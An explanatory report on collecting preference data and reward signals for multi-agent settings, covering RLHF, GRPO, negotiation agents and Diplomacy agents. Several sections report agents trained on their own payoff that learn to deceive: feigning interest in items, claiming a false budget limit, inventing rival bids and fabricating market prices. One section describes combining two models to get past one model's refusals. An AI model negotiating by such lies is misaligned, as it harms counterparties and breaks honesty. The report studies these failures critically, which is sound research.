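# Collecting preference data and training signal for multi-agent interactions

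## From rating single replies to scoring interactions

A language model learns much of its behaviour from a training signal, such as a human choice, a game score or a profit, that determines what behaviour the learning algorithm makes more likely. For chat assistants, the best-known signal is a person's judgement of a single reply. Models now also negotiate, work in teams with other models and deal with groups of people, and in those settings the result depends on what everyone does. Research on how to obtain a training signal for such interactions is newer and less settled. It draws on the older subjects of game theory and training assistants on human preferences.

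### The standard preference pipeline

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. When no formula exists for a good answer from a language model, the reward has to come from people. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2026) describes how developers use it in a book of the same name.

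The developer starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. The model produces two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater chooses the best one in what is called a preference comparison. This method works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The chosen reply may still be wrong, because the rater only compares it with the other replies shown.

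In one of the earliest rating screens, from Anthropic in 2022, raters held a conversation with the model and then picked between two possible answers at the bottom of the page. They marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. They could also add notes and rate the whole conversation. For the reward model, though, the developers reduced the eight points to a win or loss. ChatGPT has also shown ordinary users pairs of replies to choose between. Lambert reproduces one pair so similar in content that it mainly illustrates how noisy such data can be.

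The reward model is a second model, trained on these comparisons to predict how highly raters would score an output. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that yields one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

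The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ for each chosen reply over the rejected one.

Now the policy update can begin. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that chases its score too hard ends up with replies that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises

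$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

Several algorithms can carry out the update. One that recurs in the cases ahead is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, meaning a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

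$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one reply out of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful reply has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The update makes the successful reply more likely and the others less likely. Older methods train a separate network to estimate how well a reply should do, and GRPO saves computation by not needing one.

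### What a comparison of replies leaves out

In this set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. Nobody responds to the model's reply, and the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset regardless of what the model wrote.

Developers collect preferences over longer conversations, but Lambert notes that they usually ask raters to choose only at the last turn. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to collect choices throughout a conversation for DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, they showed raters an unfinished dialogue and several possible next statements. The rater's choice of the best one became the next turn, and the process repeated. The model wrote the candidates for both the user and the agent. Raters still had to make each choice without seeing how it would affect the rest of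 the conversation.

In a second task in the same project, participants tried to lure the model into breaking a particular rule, such as the one against threatening statements, and then recorded whether it had. Each judgement covered a finished conversation, but only one rule. The trained Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these attempts.

A rater who compares single replies doesn't see the partner's response or any later turns, and usually judges on behalf of one user. This matters in a hypothetical negotiation where an agent is selling a used van for a client who would accept 8,000 euros or more. The buyer's agent has offered 9,000 and can pay at most 10,000, a limit the seller's side doesn't know. The seller's agent drafts two replies. One asks for 9,400 with delivery on Friday. The other falsely claims that a rival has bid 10,500 and that the buyer has until this evening to match it.

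A rater may well prefer the bluff because it sounds firm and asks for more. The buyer's agent then believes it, cannot reach 10,500 and withdraws. Suppose the buyer would have accepted 9,400. That deal would have earned the seller 1,400 over the client's minimum and saved the buyer 600 against the limit, but now both get nothing. The dataset still records the bluff as the preferred reply, so the reward model will score similar messages higher.

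Scoring the finished negotiation by the seller's gain would correct this error, since 1,400 beats zero, but it can also reward a lie. If the buyer's limit were 11,000, the bluff would succeed at 10,500. The seller would gain 2,500 and the buyer 500, whereas the honest request would have given them 1,400 and 1,600. The seller's gain leaves out this loss to the counterparty, the other side in the deal. Neither side's gain includes harm to outsiders, people whom the deal affects although they take no part in it, such as other drivers if the van has worn brakes and neither agent mentions them.

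### Practice in late 2026

By late 2026 raters were judging much larger units of work than a single reply. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *DSArena*, a platform where people submit a data-analysis problem with their own files. Two models act as agents, running code and writing a report, and the user votes for one of the two complete analyses without knowing which model produced it. Over four months the platform collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, which were ranked using a Bradley-Terry fit. The votes are mainly for evaluating models, but the developers also offer them as data for reward models. Each vote covers a whole run, but only the user who asked for the analysis can vote, not other people affected by its conclusions.

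Laboratories have also trained agents with simulated partners. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, 59% of the tasks for general tool use involve a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. These episodes average about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, and the agent earns a reward only if the result passes every check. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also use simulated humans during reinforcement learning, to stand in for the researcher a research agent works with.

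Training with a simulated partner includes the later turns that single-reply ratings leave out, but it has side effects. After Beam was trained on tasks where the user held back information, it kept asking follow-up questions in ordinary conversations, where they were needless. Reflection AI had to add penalties to the reward to suppress the habit.

For conversational helpfulness, the same company stayed close to the older pattern. Five annotators rated each pair of replies on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and compared the model's reply with a reference reply. For helpfulness training, the company then cut every conversation down to its first user message. Of the nine attributes, only safety obviously lets annotators consider harm to anyone but the user. Overall, the unit of judgement has grown much faster than the range of people whose interests are considered.

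### Safe alone, unsafe together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents which each serve their own user well may still interact badly. Developers build and test systems in isolation, although the systems will meet in use. An agent can be aligned with the values and preferences of the person it represents and still take part in a disaster, because the outcome also depends on what the other agents do. The paper distinguishes miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people want the agents to compete.

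In the paper's own experiment on miscoordination, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models then had to clear a path in the same simulated scenes. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The models are old, and the researchers created the clash by choosing opposite rules, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't indicate how often such clashes occur in practice. The experiment does show that a rater could approve of each driver separately and miss the failure.

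The report also describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which the danger comes from a person combining models. A capable model refused harmful requests, and a weaker one complied but lacked the skill. Neither produced vulnerable code in more than 3% of attempts. When the researchers gave the hard but innocent-looking parts to the first model and the harmful parts to the second, they succeeded in 43% of attempts.

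Game theory describes such cases as Markov games, which have a set of states and several agents, each with a list of possible actions. At every step the agents act, the current state and their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In the van sale, the state includes the messages so far and both price limits, but each agent knows only one of the limits. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning. Standard RLHF simplifies this further by dropping the next state.

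The agents' rewards determine what kind of game they are playing. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all agents rank the outcomes identically, as teammates do when they win or lose together. Wanting the same prize is not enough if only one player can have it. All other games are mixed-motive, and Hammond and colleagues put the great majority of real strategic dealings in this category. The van sale is mixed-motive because both sides want a deal but disagree about the price.

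A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances breaks even on average whoever they play. A developer can therefore look for an equilibrium strategy without knowing who the opponent will be. This guarantee does not extend to other games. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right will crash. Similarly, many prices between a seller's minimum and a buyer's maximum can be equilibria, but two agents that insist on different prices will not agree.

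This affects the two most common ways to train an agent for a game, self-play and imitation learning. In self-play, the model interacts with copies or earlier versions of itself. That suits two-player zero-sum games, where a strategy close to equilibrium also works against unfamiliar opponents. In other games, self-play can settle on a convention that other players do not share. Imitation learning trains the model to reproduce recorded human actions, which teaches it the conventions people use. But mistakes compound, because a small one leads to a situation absent from the recordings, where another is more likely. In the classical analysis, which Lambert treats as an analogy for language models rather than a proof about them, an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can produce a total error on the order of $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps. If a teacher corrects the learner in the situations it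 actually reaches, the total error can fall to the order of $\epsilon L$.

Credit assignment, or working out which agent and which action led to a joint result, is also harder with several agents. GRPO compares attempts from the same starting point and attributes differences in reward to the model's own words. But in a negotiation, two attempts may earn different rewards only because the partner was more generous in one of them.

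### Four choices

Anyone who wants a training signal for interactions has to decide who the partner is, what to score, who scores it and whose gain counts. The cases that follow differ mainly in these choices.

The partner may be a copy of the model, a fixed program, a simulated person or a real one. The van sale shows how this choice affects what the model learns. The honest request earns the seller 1,400 from either buyer, while the bluff earns 2,500 from a buyer with the higher limit and nothing from one with the lower. If more than 56% of the buyers in training have the higher limit, rewarding profit teaches the model to bluff.

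A score can apply to a message, an action or the joint trajectory, which is the full record of every agent's actions and messages in one interaction. Raters can compare two trajectories much as they compare two replies. Longer records contain more of what matters but make it harder to tell which step deserves the credit.

Where the outcome is a number, a game's rules or a ledger can provide the score for free. Otherwise the judge may be another model, a paid annotator, the client or everyone the interaction affects. Price is a major factor in the choice. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's at less than a cent. But human and model judgments are not interchangeable. On 500 pairs of analyses, Sun and colleagues found that users chose the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than three language-model judges did on average.

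Whose gain counts is partly a moral question, and designers have to settle it in a formula before training starts. An own-payoff reward counts only what the learning agent or its client gains. A summed reward gives every agent the total of all participants' payoffs. Both are examples of welfare functions, which turn several parties' payoffs into one score. With the buyer who can pay 11,000, the seller gains 2,500 by bluffing and 1,400 by making the honest request, so an own-payoff reward favours the bluff. The summed reward is 3,000 either way and favours neither. A rule that scores a deal by the payoff of its worse-off party favours honesty, because that party gets 1,400 from the honest request and only 500 from the bluff.

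## Negotiators trained on their own side's gain

A negotiation ends with a price or a division of goods, so an agent's own payoff is easy to measure and use as a reward. Researchers have trained dialogue agents on this reward since at least 2017. The agents learn to get better terms, but they also learn to mislead their partners, and some lose deals that a more accommodating negotiator would have closed.

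### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned 15 cents for each dialogue and 5 cents more for a maximum score. Each pair had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. An item could be worth more points to one person than to the other, but the full set was always worth 10. Neither person could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The pairs agreed in 80% of dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average.

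The team first trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network negotiated with a partner and received its own points as the reward. If its score $r$ beat the running average $\mu$, the update made the agent's words from that dialogue more likely. If the score fell short, the update made them less likely. A word at position $t$ in a dialogue of length $T$ received the weight

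$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

A word twenty places before the end therefore counted about a third as much as the last one. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because it gives later words more credit regardless of which words won the deal.

The partner was a fixed copy of the imitation model. When the team let both models learn, the conversations moved away from human language, a problem researchers call language drift. This happens because the points depend only on the final division. Correct English earns nothing extra, so two models that learn together can settle on any string of words that both interpret in the same way. With a fixed partner that has learned only from people, the learning model still has to produce messages the partner can interpret. To limit drift further, the team added one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

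The strongest version also planned ahead. Before each turn, it drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation from each, and sent the message with the best average score. It outscored the imitation model 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached agreement with it 94% of the time.

People were less compliant. The strongest agent reached agreement with them in only 57% of dialogues, compared with 77% for the plain imitation model. When it did get a deal, it scored 8.0 to the person's 7.1. But if failed negotiations count as zero, the harder bargaining didn't raise the agent's average (4.6, compared with 4.7 for the imitation model), and it lowered the human partners' average from 5.8 to 4.2.

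Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the difference between people and the simulated partner. People often accepted a score of zero rather than give in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise, and the imitation model did not reproduce this behavior well. The agent tended to repeat one demand in slightly different words, which worked better on the partner it had trained with than on people.

The agent also learned to feign interest in items that had no value to it. In one dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it appeared to compromise by offering the books as well, keeping only the hats. The person accepted and got 6 points, while the agent got all 10 of its possible points.

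The researchers found many cases like this one, although nobody had designed the agent to deceive. People in the dataset were generally honest, so a model that only imitates them gives a deceptive message a low probability. Rewarding the agent for its own payoff raises that probability whenever the message leads to a division that is better for the agent.

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, replaced the numerical reward with written advice. Two models haggled over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, a third model read the dialogue and gave one player three suggestions. That player began the next game with the advice and the earlier dialogues in its prompt, while its rival had no record of earlier games. No model's weights changed, so any improvement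 depended on keeping that text in the prompt.

Over 500 games, the advice raised the average price that Claude-v1.3 got as a seller from $15.40 to $16.98. Suggestions drawn at random from a list of ten the researchers had written worked about as well, raising it to $16.89. Over several rounds, however, sellers that pushed for higher prices also more often failed to close a deal.

Some of the advice encouraged negotiators to make things up. One critic told a seller to mention other interested buyers, although the game had only one buyer. A GPT-4 buyer, whose critic had advised it to act surprised at the price, claimed to have seen a similar balloon elsewhere for $14. These models had already learned common sales tactics, and the instruction to get a better price was enough to elicit them. Reinforcement learning can make such existing tactics more frequent.

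### A buyer rewarded for every dollar saved

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3 to act as a buyer, using a reward that a program computes from the final price. They used 802 products from a dataset of Amazon prices for training and another 128 for testing. The seller was an unchanged copy of the same model.

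The buyer knows its budget and the seller knows its cost, but neither knows the other's limit. They have six rounds to agree. At each turn an agent writes private reasoning, a message for the other side and a formal action, such as an offer or an acceptance. The program reads the price from the action, so nobody has to interpret the conversation. It also blocks the seller from selling below cost, because otherwise the buyer might have learned to exploit a confused seller's mistakes.

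For a deal at price $P$, with budget $B$ and seller's cost $C$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

When the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, the difference is the surplus that the two sides can divide, and the reward is the buyer's share of it. One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, which left a surplus of $32.76. The trained buyer paid $30, which was $26 under budget, so its reward was 26/32.76, or about 0.79. Before training, the same model had paid $56 and scored zero.

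| Outcome for the cologne | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $23.24 | $32.76 | $0 | 1 |
| Deal at $30 | $26.00 | $6.76 | 0.79 |
| Deal at $56 | $0 | $32.76 | 0 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Buyer offers more than $56 | none | none | −1 |

A deal at $56 earns the same reward as no deal, although the seller gains $32.76 from the deal. For some products the budget is below the seller's cost, so no price suits both sides. The absolute value in the formula then makes any deal score below zero, so the buyer does best by walking away.

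Liu and colleagues trained the buyer with GRPO. In each of 60 iterations, it negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and the algorithm compared the eight attempts at the same product. If seven attempts ended at $56 and one at $30, training would make every message in the $30 purchase more likely, including any that were false or made no difference. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the objective preserved the buyer's original way of speaking except the need to be understood by a fixed seller.

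The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases. Before training, it opened with offers close to its budget. In the first 12 iterations, it learned that lower opening offers led to lower prices. By iterations 12 to 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations grew longer, the share of successful deals reached its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because failed deals earned zero, offsetting the rewards from a few very cheap purchases. Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the share of successful deals recovered. From then until iteration 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in agreement.

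The researchers attribute the last phase to better persuasion. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the wording and the offers changed together. The seller was also a single fixed model, and by iteration 30 the buyer had negotiated with it about 15,000 times. The buyer may have learned when that particular seller gives in, as well as a more general skill.

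Training had a clearer effect on how often the model offered more than its budget, which fell from 10% of test negotiations to 0.1%.

### What the buyer won and the seller lost

On the test products, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the best general-purpose model tested, earned 0.402, and the 30-billion-parameter model before training earned 0.013. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both closed about 92% of their deals, so the difference in their rewards came from the prices they negotiated. In completed deals, the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4.

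This test gave the trained buyer an advantage because it used the seller the buyer had trained against. In a second test, GPT-5.4 played the seller. The trained buyer earned a reward of 0.408, while another copy of GPT-5.4 earned 0.182 as the buyer. Both rewards were roughly half what they had been in the first test, so the trained buyer's lead did not depend only on familiarity with one seller. But it closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

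Liu and colleagues report the buyer's reward but not the seller's, though their figures allow a rough estimate of it. Each completed deal divides a surplus that the formula scales to 1. If a deal was possible on every test product, the trained buyer's negotiations produced an average surplus of 0.75, of which the buyer kept 0.41 and the seller 0.34. With GPT-5.4 as the buyer, the average was 0.91, and the seller kept 0.73. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained buyer therefore raised the buyer's average surplus by about 0.23 and lowered the seller's by about 0.39. The total fell by about 0.16 because fewer deals closed.

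The researchers also instructed some sellers to plead for a better price in sad and desperate language. The trained buyer earned 0.695 from them and GPT-5.4 earned 0.380. The paper calls other models' softness in this test "artificial empathy" and counts resistance to it as robustness. This makes sense if the desperation is an act, since a client wouldn't want an agent that gives money to anyone who begs. But the reward would have been the same if the seller's need had been real.

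### A false limit of $30

In the cologne transcript, the buyer offered $10 and said that it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted. The buyer's budget was $56, and it had noted in its private reasoning before its final offer that even $35 was affordable.

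In the same sale, the untrained buyer offered $56 and truthfully called this its maximum budget, and the seller took all of it. That buyer scored 0, while the trained buyer scored 0.79 with its false statement. An algorithm that learns only from this difference in scores will make similar false statements more likely.

Training was only one source of the bluff. The buyer's instructions included a sample message in which a buyer says it is on a tight budget and asks for a price of $10, and the trained buyer's opening line nearly copied it. The seller, which had no training in negotiation, also bluffed. It said it could not go below $30 when its cost was $23.24.

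The formula has no term for honesty. A false statement lowers the buyer's reward only if it prevents a good deal, as the invented bid could in the van sale. Each negotiation is a single sale, so a seller who discovers the bluff afterward has no later negotiation in which to respond. The seller's interests affect the buyer's reward only because the seller can refuse a deal.

A checkable reward could partly cover honesty. The program that calculates the score already has the buyer's $56 budget, so it could deduct points when the buyer claims a lower maximum. It would need a reliable way to recognise such claims in ordinary language, and detecting other lies, such as an invented price at another shop, would require other records. A summed reward would not help much because, as in the van sale, it is the same at any price between the two limits, so it would remove the reason to bargain along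 with the reason to bluff about price.

### Fixed partners and self-play

Keeping the partner fixed, as Lewis's team did in 2017, prevents the two sides from inventing a private language, but the reward then measures success only against that partner. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, show how serious this problem can be. They trained sellers with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters against two fixed buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The contracts had seven to ten terms, and each seller's reward depended on how much the final contract was worth to its own side. The researchers then tested every seller in 1,152 negotiations with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which is a later model from the same family as the training buyers.

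One of the smallest sellers trained with ten times the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Its average score rose, but the gain came mainly from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra. The experiment used one buyer from each model family, so it can't separate the effect of the family from that of the individual model. The seller's writing also got worse. In 92% of its turns, the message to the buyer included fragments of code meant for the scoring program, and more than half of its turns began with "I appreciate". The seller learned habits that suited a narrow set of opponents even though a program had calculated every reward exactly.

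Self-play avoids a static opponent because the opponent improves along with the learner. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Impasse* that self-play can halt learning. In one of their games, two players negotiate exchanges of five kinds of resources, and the player with the more valuable stock at the end wins. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. As self-play continued, almost every game came to end the same way.

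The algorithm learns from the difference between a game's result, $R$, and the expected result, $b$, written $A = R - b$. If every game ends in a draw, $R$ and $b$ are both zero, and the algorithm gets no signal favoring one way of playing over another. The model's win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell sharply even though the training reward and the length of the games both increased.

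The proposed remedy keeps two running averages of the reward, one that reacts quickly to recent games and one that reacts slowly. If the averages agree and the outcomes are nearly uniform, the algorithm treats learning as stuck. It then raises the expected result $b$ for the common outcome and lowers it for rare ones, so that games with rare outcomes have a larger advantage. With this change, a four-billion-parameter model won 32% of its negotiation games against three outside models, compared with 21% for the best earlier method.

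These win rates are a poor measure of a trade's quality. Resource exchange is naturally a mixed-motive game, since both players can gain by swapping what they value less for what they value more. Scoring only who finishes ahead makes it zero-sum, so an exchange that benefits both players earns nothing extra unless it changes the winner.

A third option is to use several partners. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained their models against one fixed opponent and recommend more diverse opponents for future work. Tabacof and Joglekar advise developers to test negotiators on buyers from more than one model family. Neither measure would necessarily have revealed that people walk away from stubborn agents, as they did in 2017. To discover that, a developer needs human partners or a good model of them. The builders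 of Diplomacy agents tied self-play to such a model.

### How firm the agents became

Training on outcome rewards also made models firmer in several other settings. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method called SocialRL to train a four-billion-parameter model at Microsoft on six tasks, including dividing items, negotiating a job offer, haggling over second-hand goods and scheduling a meeting. In each task, the agent's reward is its own outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward formula for the item-splitting tasks includes an efficient division in which neither side envies the other, but only to adjust for the difficulty of the case, so a better result for the agent always earns a higher reward.

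In the second-hand market, 3% of the buyer's opening offers were below its private target price before training, and 78% were after. For one item listed at $275, the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and paid $190.

Training also changed the model's language. Hua's team first had the model imitate example negotiations and then used reinforcement learning. The untrained buyer mentioned its private target in 53% of messages, and imitation reduced this to 1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" to 13%.

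Part of this firmness rested on invented evidence. References to market prices rose from 4% of messages to 30% during the imitation stage, although the task supplied no such prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model fabricated some of them. The timing suggests that the habit came from imitation rather than the reward, but the reward counted only the agreed price, so later training did not penalize the habit.

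In the scheduling task, the model arranged fewer meetings after calendar training but got the best slot more often. A version without calendar training arranged a meeting in 92% of cases and got the best available slot for the person it represented in 16%. With calendar training, it arranged a meeting in 74% of cases and got the best slot in 38%. The reward is zero if no meeting takes place or if the meeting takes place in the slot that suits the other person best, which may be a poor match for clients who mainly want the meeting to happen.

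Firm bargaining does not always reduce the number of deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The model that won the largest share of the surplus also had the highest deal rate. It opened with ambitious prices and then made measured concessions. A model that conceded quickly had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate when it played the buyer.

The same researchers' training experiments on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters went less smoothly. Imitating synthetic negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but lost some of the surplus. By contrast, the 30-billion-parameter buyer had moved towards better prices. Bergemann's team blame their reward design, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a losing deal.

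The score for a failed negotiation therefore matters. Suppose a seller can accept a contract worth 0.5 or hold out for one worth 0.8 and risk reaching no agreement. If failure scores 0, holding out pays when it succeeds more than 62.5% of the time. Tabacof and Joglekar score failure at −0.3, which raises the threshold to about 73%. Their penalty makes even the worst possible contract better for the seller than no agreement, so it discourages stubbornness but also leaves the seller with no good reason to walk away.

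Their study is unusual in measuring the effect on the other side. At the standard learning rate, the sellers with 12 and 31 billion parameters improved by 0.063 and 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. In the negotiations that closed both before and after training, the buyer's loss equalled 88% and 93% of the seller's gain, so these sellers had mostly learned to take a larger share of a total that barely changed.

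At three times that learning rate, the buyer's loss was only 55% and 48% of the seller's gain, so the total rose. This can happen when a contract has several terms, because the seller can give up something that matters little to it and a lot to the buyer. With the same own-payoff reward, bargaining mostly shifted value from buyer to seller at the lower rate but produced some joint gain at the higher one. The main planned difference was the size of the updates. The researchers trained each version only once and chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be replicated before a developer relies on it.

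The larger sellers also made bolder openings at the higher rate. Before training, the 31-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations, and after training it did so in nearly all of them. The openings asked for contracts worth 0.76 to the seller on average, and the final deals were worth about 0.62. The buyers may have negotiated around the first proposal, although the experiment doesn't show that the openings caused the better results.

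### The case for scoring profit

Designers have practical reasons to prefer this signal, starting with the fact that a program can calculate it exactly and in any quantity. The 30-billion-parameter buyer completed more than 30,000 training negotiations. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, so one judgement on each negotiation would have cost over $30,000. Human raters would also need information that the conversation lacks. Someone who reads only the messages about the cologne can't tell whether $30 was a bargain or close to the buyer's limit.

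In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious claim that training on profit corrects a fault caused by human ratings. They argue that raters tend to reward agreeableness and superficial helpfulness, so models trained on ratings concede too much. In their experiment, a seller negotiated privately with several buyers and had too few messages to question them all at length. General-purpose models tended to fixate on the highest early bid instead of finding out which buyer could pay most, while a seller trained on its own surplus learned to question the other buyers. Because the channels were private, no buyer could check a claim about a rival's bid, so the seller could bluff as in the van sale.

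There is good evidence that ordinary assistants concede too much. In another of the SocialRL tasks, an online marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its maximum price or its budget. A client would reasonably complain if a human agent did this, and loyalty to a client has to include some protection of the client's secrets. An agent can also keep a limit private without lying about it. The buyer in the cologne sale could have offered $30 without saying whether it could pay more.

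The evidence that human ratings cause the problem, or couldn't fix it, is weaker. The trained buyer's rivals in the cologne experiment were general-purpose models with no extra training in negotiation, so none had learned from people's ratings of finished deals. Raters who knew the budget and saw the final price might also have preferred the $30 purchase, and they could have marked down the false limit if they objected to it.

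The formula is also hard to use outside a simulation, because the buyer's developer doesn't know the seller's true cost. This is a small obstacle in the standard form of GRPO, where all attempts at one product share the same gap between budget and cost, and the algorithm rescales their rewards anyway. A reward based on only the budget and the price would give nearly the same signal, apart from the relative size of the fixed penalty for overspending.

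Everything else the client cares about is harder to quantify. A shop owner may want to buy from the same supplier next month, or may not want an agent to lie on the shop's behalf. The sale price doesn't show either preference, so the developer would have to ask the owner.

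## How Cicero and Diplodocus stayed close to human play

Training with a fixed partner or by self-play doesn't reliably prepare an agent to play with people. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta looked for a better method in the board game Diplomacy. They trained agents by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a model of how people play. This produced Diplodocus, which plays without talking, and Cicero, which also negotiates in English.

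### Seven players and 34 supply centres

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. Each begins with three or four units. A player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright, but many games end in a draw. A common formula then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

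All players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's, and attacks on a defended place need support. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but they don't have to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages and have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

A support order works only if it exactly matches the order of the unit it supports. Suppose France and England both want to take a centre from Germany and could attack either Holland or Kiel. If France moves on Holland while England supports a move on Kiel, the attack fails, although either plan would have worked if both had chosen it. Each plan is an equilibrium. The fixed total makes the game zero-sum as a whole, but two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five. So the guarantee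 that equilibrium play offers in two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply.

### DORA, an agent without human data

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without any human games. On each turn, DORA considers a set of promising orders for every player. A neural network called the value function estimates the final scores each combination would lead to. DORA computes an approximate Nash equilibrium over these orders, chooses its own orders from it, and adjusts the value function towards the equilibrium's expected result.

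The team first tried this on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA, trained by self-play alone, reached superhuman strength, averaging 87% over 26 games against top players of that variant, or 78% after a correction for luck.

With seven players, DORA did badly against agents it hadn't trained with. One DORA in a game with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data, scored 11%. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so SearchBot's general strength doesn't explain DORA's low score. Even when both agents were DORAs from separate training runs, each scored only between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. Apparently each run had settled on its own conventions, and an agent that didn't share them did poorly.

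The researchers also started self-play from networks trained on human games. Their best version scored 36% against six SearchBots, but to reach that score they had to keep its human-trained generator of candidate orders fixed and stop training early. Starting from human play therefore helps, but self-play can gradually undo the benefit.

### A penalty for unusual moves

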